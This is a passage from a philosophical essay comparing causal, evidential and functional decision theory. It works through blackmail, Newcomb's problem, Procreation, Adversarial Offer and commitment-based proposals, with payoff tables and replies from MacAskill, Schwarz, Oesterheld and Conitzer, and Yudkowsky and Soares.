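MacAskill thinks causal decision theorists can keep what is attractive in this without calling it rational to refuse to pay. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines whether something is right, from a decision procedure, the method someone uses to choose. In chess, checkmate determines who wins. But a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly, so good players follow rules such as not bringing the queen out too early.

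MacAskill also notes that a theory can assess things other than acts, such as characters, motives and rules. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly asking which decision procedure would serve an agent best over a lifetime, and then judging acts by whether they fit that procedure. CDT and EDT judge acts directly, so he finds it odd to compare FDT with them as rivals.

MacAskill suggests "global" CDT, which applies the causal test to everything, so the right disposition is the one with the best expected consequences, and the right act is chosen the same way. A target who may still influence blackmailers should be disposed to refuse, but if one of them threatens him anyway, the right act is to pay. MacAskill thinks "rational irrationality" is a misleading name for this, because the disposition is rational and the act of refusing is irrational, so no single thing is both.

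Global CDT can guide the threatened man even though it implies that being a refuser is better for him and refusing is worse, because the first verdict applies to an earlier time. Once the demand has arrived and no other blackmailer will ever assess him, his disposition can only leave him 8 worse off. According to global CDT, he should then pay, and drop the disposition if he can't pay otherwise. If his character is so firm that he can't bring himself to pay, this advice won't help him, but it may still be correct. Parfit makes this point about Kate, whose overwork can be irrational even if her desires made it inevitable, because she could have worked less if her desires had been different.

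The complaint is more serious before the threat is made. Under global CDT, the target should become someone who will refuse, but he knows that by the same theory he should pay once the demand comes. If he expects to pay, he hasn't become a refuser, and a blackmailer who predicts accurately will realise this. The target can become a refuser only by making sure that he won't follow CDT when the demand comes, as in the toxin puzzle.

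MacAskill would accept this. He compares the case to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Someone who keeps promises and stands by friends without calculating may do more good than someone who applies the consequentialist test to every decision. Parfit likewise argues that a theory can be true even if it is "self-effacing", meaning that it tells people to believe something else. The target could therefore use another theory to make his decisions while CDT remained the correct account of which decisions were right. FDT is more convenient because a refuser can both believe it and follow it, but the true theory of rational choice need not be convenient to believe.

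### A causal agent that can rewrite itself

Defenders of FDT often argue that agents who follow other theories would switch to FDT if they could, but this is only partly true of agents who follow CDT.

Suppose an agent that follows CDT rewrites its own decision procedure today. It will choose the procedure with the best causal consequences from today on. Its choice will affect what blackmailers find when they assess it in the future, so it will make itself refuse those blackmailers if they are accurate enough. But it cannot change what blackmailers found if they assessed it yesterday. If one of them has sent a demand, refusing will lose 9 and paying will lose 1, so it will make itself pay them. Theorists sometimes call the resulting agent "son of CDT".

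Whether the rewritten agent pays depends on when the blackmailer gathered her information, not on when she makes her threat. If she copied the agent's program yesterday and uses the copy in ten years, the rewritten agent will still pay her. She can work out from the copy how the agent was going to rewrite itself, and therefore that it will pay, so she has good reason to keep the copy and use it. FDT would recommend refusing her if she is accurate enough and her prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure.

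An agent may not know which kind of blackmailer it is dealing with. Suppose it must choose one response to all demands. Let w be the probability that its blackmailer will make a fresh assessment with 99% accuracy. If she won't, she has already decided to send a demand. Making itself refuse instead of pay gains the agent 0.9 in the first case and loses it 8 in the second, so it will do so only if

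0.9w > 8(1 − w)

which requires w to be more than about 90%.

A follower of FDT may find it arbitrary to divide equally accurate blackmailers this way. But the causal agent does so for the same reason that the target pays. It cannot now influence an assessment made yesterday, just as the target cannot influence a threat he has already received. Rewriting itself lets the agent make a choice earlier, but it still makes that choice in the same way.

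### Loyalty to a past commitment

A proposal published in July 2026 tries to end the dispute by conceding the word "rational". It suggests that defenders of FDT have been mistaken in thinking they were doing decision theory, the study of which choices are rational. It calls their subject "commitment theory", the study of how we should make our future selves act irrationally.

The proposal is that the reader make a "great commitment" now, by resolving always to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. Someone who has made it will refuse the blackmailer and pay the driver who rescued him from the desert. He pays out of something like loyalty to his past self, even though he thinks paying is obviously irrational. According to the proposal, commitment theory makes the same recommendations as FDT without any claims about changing the past or about other realities.

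It applies even to Bomb. In the proposal's version, the right-hand box covers the agent's living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The agent weeps, reaches for that box and finds he can't take it. He decides that being unlucky doesn't entitle him to betray his past self, and he sets off the bomb. The proposal treats whether anyone could do this as an empirical question. As a milder example of the same ability, it mentions people who get up early because they told themselves to the night before.

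Commitment theory agrees with the causal decision theorist that the rational act after a threat is to pay, so it is no objection to the causal argument. It adds a single disposition to global CDT, one that covers situations nobody foresaw. A target who had resolved only to refuse blackmailers would have no resolution to guide him in the desert, but the great commitment covers both cases.

It is less clear what makes the committed person refuse. If his commitment makes him unable to pay, he has nothing left to decide. If he could pay but values loyalty more than the 8 he would save, he should refuse even under CDT, as should a man with enough pride. If neither is true, he refuses while believing that he has most reason to pay. People do act like this, but a target who hopes to deter an accurate blackmailer needs to be nearly certain that he would act this way.

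According to the proposal, making the great commitment is tautologically good. Schwarz's case Newcomb's Revenge casts doubt on the corresponding claim about Newcomb's problem. In this case, a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, but those committed to taking one box in the original get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. Whether to commit in advance therefore depends on which demon you are more likely to meet. A reader replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. That may be right, but it is a claim about the world, not a tautology. The great commitment could allow for such facts, since it covers only what it would have been good to commit to, but then you have to estimate how common each kind of predictor is to know what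 it requires.

A further problem is that the great commitment covers whatever it *would have been* good to commit to, even if nobody made the commitment. Someone who makes the great commitment today must therefore refuse even a blackmailer who assessed him yesterday. A causal agent would instead make the narrower change described above, which protects it against future assessments and leaves it free to pay a blackmailer who has already assessed it.

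According to the proposal, the difference hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough. To exploit someone's earlier self, a blackmailer would have to distinguish a person who was going to make the great commitment from one who already followed FDT. In practice this is probably right, and it means most people would lose little by making the wider commitment. But it depends on the assumption that they won't meet the kind of blackmailer the dispute is about.

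The proposal offers little to a target who never made the commitment and has just received a demand. He could make it now, but the blackmailer has already assessed him, so he would give up 8 and deter nobody. He also can't refuse out of loyalty to his past self, who never asked him to. FDT still prescribes refusal as the rational act. Commitment theory drops that claim, and without it he has no reason to refuse.

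## Whether agents who refuse do better

Yudkowsky and Soares's more direct reason for calling refusal rational is that agents who refuse get more of what they want. They call this the argument from utility and say that their other arguments for FDT get their force from it. Applied to blackmail, its premises are that refusers end up with more utility than payers, and that the right theory of rational choice is the one whose followers end up with the most utility. To support the second premise, they ask us to imagine hiding decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter, in case she adopts the "correct" theory and does worse because of it.

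### Whom to count

Whether the first premise is true depends on which agents we count. The table gives two averages for the running case, where the blackmailer is 99% accurate.

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Average over everyone she assesses | −0.99 | −0.09 |
| Average over those she threatens | −1 | −9 |

Defenders of FDT use the first row. Schwarz uses the second when he says that someone who actually faces the choice does "dramatically better" by following CDT.

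A causal decision theorist can't use the second row as her measure in general, even though it looks natural for her. In XOR Blackmail, payers do far better than refusers among the people who get letters, yet CDT recommends refusing. She has to compare only people who are alike in everything their choices can't influence. The blackmailer's victims meet this condition, since each has received a demand and will lose either 1 or 9, but the people who get letters about termites don't, because only some of their houses are infested. With this condition added, the second row does favour paying, but the condition is just CDT's instruction to hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't influence, which a follower of FDT has no reason to accept.

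We could also ask whether refusing or paying gives an agent more utility over its whole lifetime. Schwarz describes this as the question an engineer would ask when choosing a decision rule for an agent. The answer depends on which blackmailers the agent will meet. Suppose it can't tell accurate blackmailers from those who threaten everybody. If it meets 20 blackmailers who are 99% accurate and one who threatens everybody, it can expect to lose 10.8 by always refusing and 20.8 by always paying. If it meets five accurate ones and one who threatens everybody, it can expect to lose 9.45 by always refusing and 5.95 by always paying.

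MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly have this lifetime measure in mind. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he objects that no theory does best by this measure in every world. In a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, for example, he would want his daughter to follow anything else. He adds that a real person would do best to use a collection of rough rules of thumb rather than any of the three theories, because nobody's brain could do the calculations.

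He also notices that what he would hope for his daughter depends on what he knows. If a long-dead predictor had filled her boxes and he didn't know what was in them, he would hope that she took one box, but if he knew and she didn't, he would hope that she took both. Similarly, a father who doesn't know whether anyone has threatened his daughter should hope that she is a refuser, but a father who has seen the letter on her doormat should hope that she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be "great news" to hear that she follows FDT, which is true before the letter comes. But they criticise EDT for choosing acts by how good the news of them would be, so they need some other reason to infer that a theory is correct from the fact that it would be good news that she followed it.

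*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* sets this whole discussion aside on the ground that decision theory is about which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. A commenter replied that you are welcome to "define your way to victory". The commenter has a point, since the argument from utility is an attempt to show that the two questions have the same answer.

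### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem have long taunted people who take both with the argument from success: if taking both boxes is so rational, why aren't you rich? Lewis explains in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) why this doesn't move him. He thinks nobody has a choice between a million and a thousand, although one-boxers think they do. The million is either already waiting or it isn't, and he can't choose between taking it and leaving it in either case.

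*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes an influential version of this reply from Joyce's 1999 book. A follower of CDT gets the most she can given what is in the opaque box, and a follower of EDT does not. A two-boxer usually finds the opaque box empty, so she could have had nothing or $1,000, and she took the $1,000. A one-boxer usually finds it full, so he took $1,000,000 when he could have had $1,001,000. He is richer because the predictor offered him more, and his winnings are no evidence of which of them chose better.

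The reply also applies to blackmail. A payer usually has to choose between losing 1 and losing 9, and she loses 1. A refuser usually loses nothing, but only because nobody blackmails him. Comparing their losses doesn't show which of them chose better, because they usually don't face the same choice.

But the blackmailer threatens the payer because the payer would pay, whereas a card dealer doesn't look into how each player would play a weak hand before deciding who gets one. So the payer can't put her bad options down to luck. Schwarz accepts that we should count such effects, at least when they are consequences of the agent's own dispositions. Yudkowsky and Soares go further. They allow that agents may have no say in which decision procedure they use, but think they do have a say in which act they output. On their view, an agent who wants blackmailers to leave her alone only has to be someone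 who predictably refuses.

This weakens the causal reply without defeating it. The payer's character contributed to her losses because it produced the threat, but her act of paying didn't produce it. Similarly, if a man has lost a good job through drinking, his income reflects badly on his drinking, but he may still be choosing well among the jobs left to him. So the causal decision theorist can explain why payers are poorer without admitting that they chose badly. The theorist hasn't shown that they chose well, however, having again held fixed the options that the blackmailer's prediction produced.

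A cruder version of the reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such predictors are possible. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers take whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who makes those people rich and punishes everyone else. Nobody would adopt the theory for that reason. But we already know that the alphabetical rule leads to bad choices nearly everywhere else, whereas the rationality of taking one box is in dispute, so they are right that calling one-boxers irrational begs the question. Lewis's version is better because it relies on what each person could have had, without first assuming that anyone is irrational.

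### Two cases in which followers of FDT do worse

Schwarz offers two counterexamples to the claim that followers of FDT do better. In one, somebody punishes followers of FDT by giving them choices between bad options and worse ones, while giving followers of CDT choices between excellent ones. An engineer who expected her agent to face this treatment would be wise not to make it follow FDT.

The reader who commented in January 2019 answered that no decision theory can protect its followers from someone who punishes them for following it. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that it is unrealistic to ask a theory to win everywhere, since for any theory we can invent a problem that rewards people for following a rival theory. The example therefore refutes only the claim that FDT does best in every possible environment, and Yudkowsky and Soares never made that claim.

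Schwarz's other case, Procreation, is more interesting because nobody in it is trying to punish anyone. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a good chance that his father would have had none.

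Let a life without children be worth 10 to him, a miserable life with children 6, and never existing 0. Suppose there is a one-half probability that his father's decision used the same FDT calculation as his, and that otherwise he would have been born anyway. If the calculation outputs "have children", he exists and gets 6. If it outputs "don't", he has an even chance of 0 or 10, for an expected value of 5. He should therefore have children under FDT, but under CDT and EDT he should have none, since he already exists and would get 10.

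In the blackmail case, the blackmailer studied the target, so his disposition helped determine whether she wrote to him. The man's disposition had no effect on his father, who decided before the man existed. Schwarz allows that an agent should get credit for the effects of his own dispositions, but FDT also gives him credit for what other people did if they were running the same calculation.

The reader who commented on the case in 2019 objected that the father needed a reason to have children too. Perhaps he also owed his existence to a father who followed FDT, and so on back through the generations. But some ancestor must have been the first, with no such father. He would have chosen the happier life and had no children, so none of his descendants would exist. In October 2022, another reader argued more simply that the father and son can't have faced the same problem, because the father's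 existence didn't depend on his own choice in the way the son's does.

Schwarz replied that he had said only that the man has *reason to believe* his father faced the same choice. That seems to be enough to keep the story from being contradictory, though it is strange. FDT takes an agent's beliefs as its input, so father and son can run the same calculation if each believes the same things about his own father. The first ancestor's belief would be false, but he would still act on it, and his descendants' beliefs could then be true.

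A third reader complained in January 2022 that the problem changes with the theory of the person facing it. A follower of CDT who has no children lives well, but a follower of FDT who makes the same choice is never born. One defender of FDT therefore rewrote the case so that the father always followed the same theory as his child. Followers of FDT then have children and are miserable, while followers of CDT are never born, because their fathers chose not to have them.

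In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a critic answers that followers of FDT could still do better by remaining childless, as followers of CDT do. His opponent objects that following CDT was never an option, since the question was only whether to have children. They disagree about whom to count, as people do over blackmail, but Procreation is harder for the defender of FDT. A refuser whom the blackmailer leaves alone exists and has kept his money, while a person who was never born has lost nothing and can't be included in any survey. If we count only people who exist, the followers of FDT in this case are all miserable and any followers of CDT are not. Schwarz says he can't see even a meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here.

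### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares try to exclude cases like these by claiming success only in "fair" problems. A problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. It is unfair if someone scans her brain and punishes her for following FDT. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why people take one box, as long as they do so predictably. The blackmail problem is fair by the same standard, because the blackmailer threatens people who would pay, whatever theory they follow. Procreation is probably unfair, because what happens to the man depends partly on his father's behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

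Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define fairness precisely, and a footnote gives an example of the difficulty. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, the FDT agent in their paper, and punishes anyone who does the same thing as the copy. Fiona always loses because the copy does whatever she does, but an agent who follows another theory may win. The game seems to satisfy their definition of fairness, since the punishment depends only on what people do, but it is plainly rigged against Fiona. They think her results should be compared with those of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself, but they don't know a general way to find the matching problem for each theory.

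Schwarz's deeper objection is that "depends on" can mean different things. If it means evidential dependence, followers of EDT will often do better than followers of FDT, and will say that this is the right standard. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box as well as on what the agent does. The blackmail case isn't fair either, because the target's loss depends partly on whether the blackmailer has written. Schwarz has a vague idea of a third reading on which followers of FDT do get more in many fair problems, but he thinks it is "tailored to FDT".

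This is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares because they make the same complaint about dominance, the principle that you should never choose an act when another is sometimes better and never worse. Causal decision theorists use dominance to argue for taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that each theory has its own notion of dominance, depending on what it holds fixed, so dominance can't settle which theory is right. They say this is why they prefer to compare theories by the utility they achieve. But calculating that utility also requires holding something fixed, and the theories disagree about what to hold fixed.

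The October 2022 reader hoped to avoid the problem by treating thought experiments like the unit tests that programmers use to check a piece of code. You write the problem as a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and a theory passes if its strategy gets the highest score. He claimed that only FDT passes every test. Schwarz replied that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his lights FDT fails all the tests in his post. Writing the blackmail case as a program shows what he means. If the program starts before the blackmailer makes her prediction, refusing scores −0.09 and paying scores −0.99. If it starts with the letter on the table, refusing scores −9 and paying scores −1. The code would be precise either way, and the programmer would have settled the dispute by choosing the first line. (Demski's criterion, which uses the probabilities before any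 observation, amounts to choosing the earlier start.)

Restricting the argument from utility to fair problems doesn't make it neutral. The restriction does give a reasonable answer to the objection about a demon who punishes followers of FDT, because on any view we learn little about how well people choose from cases in which their choices make no difference.

### A trade that loses money

Followers of CDT also have a success problem, and Lewis's reply doesn't remove it so easily. In Newcomb's problem they end up with less than other people, but they never lose money they already had. A follower of CDT who expected the opaque box to be empty would not pay more than $1,000 to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a case in which a follower of CDT chooses to lose money when he could have kept what he had.

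In a case called Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes priced at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he knows this. He is unable to randomise his choice in a way she can't predict.

The box he buys contains $3 only if she was wrong, so he gets an average of 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar, a loss of 25 cents. Under EDT he should buy nothing, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think the same is true under Levinstein and Soares's theory.

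A buyer who follows CDT treats the contents of the boxes as already settled, so he relies on his present beliefs about them. Let p₁ be his probability that the seller predicted he would buy the first box, and p₂ the same for the second. The first box contains money with probability 1 − p₁ and the second with probability 1 − p₂. Since p₁ and p₂ can't add up to more than 1, at least one of them is no more than 0.5. At least one box therefore has a probability of at least 0.5 of containing $3, and buying it for $1 seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. He buys it, but once he has chosen, he realises that the seller probably predicted his choice and that the box is probably empty.

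Oesterheld and Conitzer then extend the case so that the buyer is certain to lose. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that on Tuesday he would buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so under CDT he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by declining both offers.

The table compares what a causal agent usually finds when he looks back on three of these cases.

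| Case | What he could have had | What he got |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000, the better |
| Adversarial Offer | −$1, $0 or $2 | −$1, the worst |
| Blackmail | −1 or −9 | −1, the better |

A causal decision theorist can say that he made the best of his situation in Newcomb's problem, but he usually can't say so after Adversarial Offer, because the other box had $3 in it and he could have left both alone and paid nothing.

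One response open to causal decision theorists is to deny that anyone could predict a causal agent well enough. But the seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. The causal agent will still value one of the boxes at 5 cents or more above its price, but he will lose about 5 cents on average by buying it. People are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of some 2.2 million.

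If an agent chose between the boxes by tossing a coin, the seller would predict his choice correctly only half the time, and the agent would gain 50 cents on average. But CDT never gives him a positive reason to prefer the coin to picking a box himself. The seller could also watch him and empty both boxes if he tosses the coin. Tossing it would then cost him a dollar, so he would go back to picking a box deliberately.

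Other responses change the theory. Some causal decision theorists require a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best once you know you are going to make it. No option in Adversarial Offer is ratifiable. If the buyer knows he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he knows he will buy neither, both are probably full, so buying one looks better. Schwarz accepts a ratifiability condition and holds that when no option meets it, one should be in a stable state of indecision, in which no option looks better than staying undecided. Here that seems to mean being evenly torn between the boxes. Whether the buyer then loses money depends on whether the seller can predict how his indecision will end.

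A more cautious causal agent could consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the one under which it does worst. He would buy neither box, because each is probably empty under at least one distribution. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is better by $1,000 under every distribution. He would also pay the blackmailer, because once he has her letter, paying is better by 8 whatever else he believes.

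Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a "policy" version of CDT, whose followers do whatever they would have committed to before their first decision. This prevents the certain loss, but it doesn't help in the single offer, and its advice depends on trivial events. Suppose that on Thursday an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans his brain, and on Saturday he faces Newcomb's problem. He should take one box because his first decision came before the scan, but if he hadn't had the peppermint to decide about, he should take both. Likewise, a blackmail target would have to refuse if he had decided about a peppermint before the blackmailer assessed him, and could pay if he hadn't.

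Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. It counts heavily against the second premise of the causal argument, that an agent should compare options only by what they would bring about. But it gives the blackmail target no reason to refuse. The buyer goes wrong by relying on a belief about the seller's prediction, because his own choice will overturn that belief. The target relies on no such belief, because he has read the letter, and he will not regret paying. Unlike the buyer, he also cannot walk away without loss. A follower of EDT turns down both boxes but still pays the blackmailer, as does the cautious causal agent.

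Sellers and accurate blackmailers both have a reason to seek out causal agents. Causal decision theorists already accept that this is a disadvantage of being such an agent.

### Blackmailers who don't wait for a prediction

The refuser's advantage also depends on the blackmailer leaving people alone when she expects them to refuse. If she sends the same demand to everybody and ignores her predictions, then even if those predictions are perfect, a target who always refuses loses 9 and a target who pays loses 1. Paying is then better whether the choice is assessed before or after the threat.

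Under FDT, he should pay her. No arrow runs from the output of his decision procedure to her decision to write, so changing the output would not remove the threat. He loses 1, as a follower of CDT would. Against this blackmailer, FDT does as well as CDT and much better than refusing everyone out of pride.

This gives blackmailers a reason to ignore predictions. Suppose, as before, that a payment is worth 1 to the blackmailer and that exposing someone leaves her 2 worse off. Suppose also that her predictions are perfect. She can either threaten only the people she expects to pay, or commit to threatening everyone and exposing anyone who refuses. Each cell below lists the target's payoff first and hers second.

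| | He pays if threatened | He always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| She threatens only expected payers | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| She threatens everybody | −1, 1 | −9, −2 |

If the target's refusal is settled before the blackmailer picks her policy, she does better by leaving him alone, and he keeps everything. If she commits first, without regard to what people like him would do, he does better by paying. Each therefore wants the other to have to take their policy as given.

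Committing first may not be enough to make followers of FDT pay. Suppose the blackmailer committed herself last year because she expected them to give in to anyone who had done so. Her commitment then depends on a prediction of their decision procedure. By the reasoning Yudkowsky and Soares use for Mechanical Blackmail, the procedure should output "refuse", since she would then have had no reason to commit herself. But she can reason in the same way about them. She may hold firm because she expects agents to pay once they see that she won't back down. If neither gives way, the victim loses 9 and she loses 2.

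To apply FDT here, the target would have to know whether the blackmailer's policy depends on his or his on hers. Nobody has a general method for determining this, and there may be no obvious answer when two agents are each reasoning about the other. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the difficulty in their case by stipulating that the blackmailer starts her program if and only if she predicts payment. Given that stipulation and a perfect predictor, followers of FDT do escape blackmail, but it doesn't follow that they would escape a blackmailer who could choose how to respond to her predictions.

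Even a blackmailer who relies on predictions would like her targets to think she doesn't. A follower of FDT pays if he believes she writes to everybody, so she has a reason to make her letter look like one of thousands. She can then expect him to pay, so she sends it.
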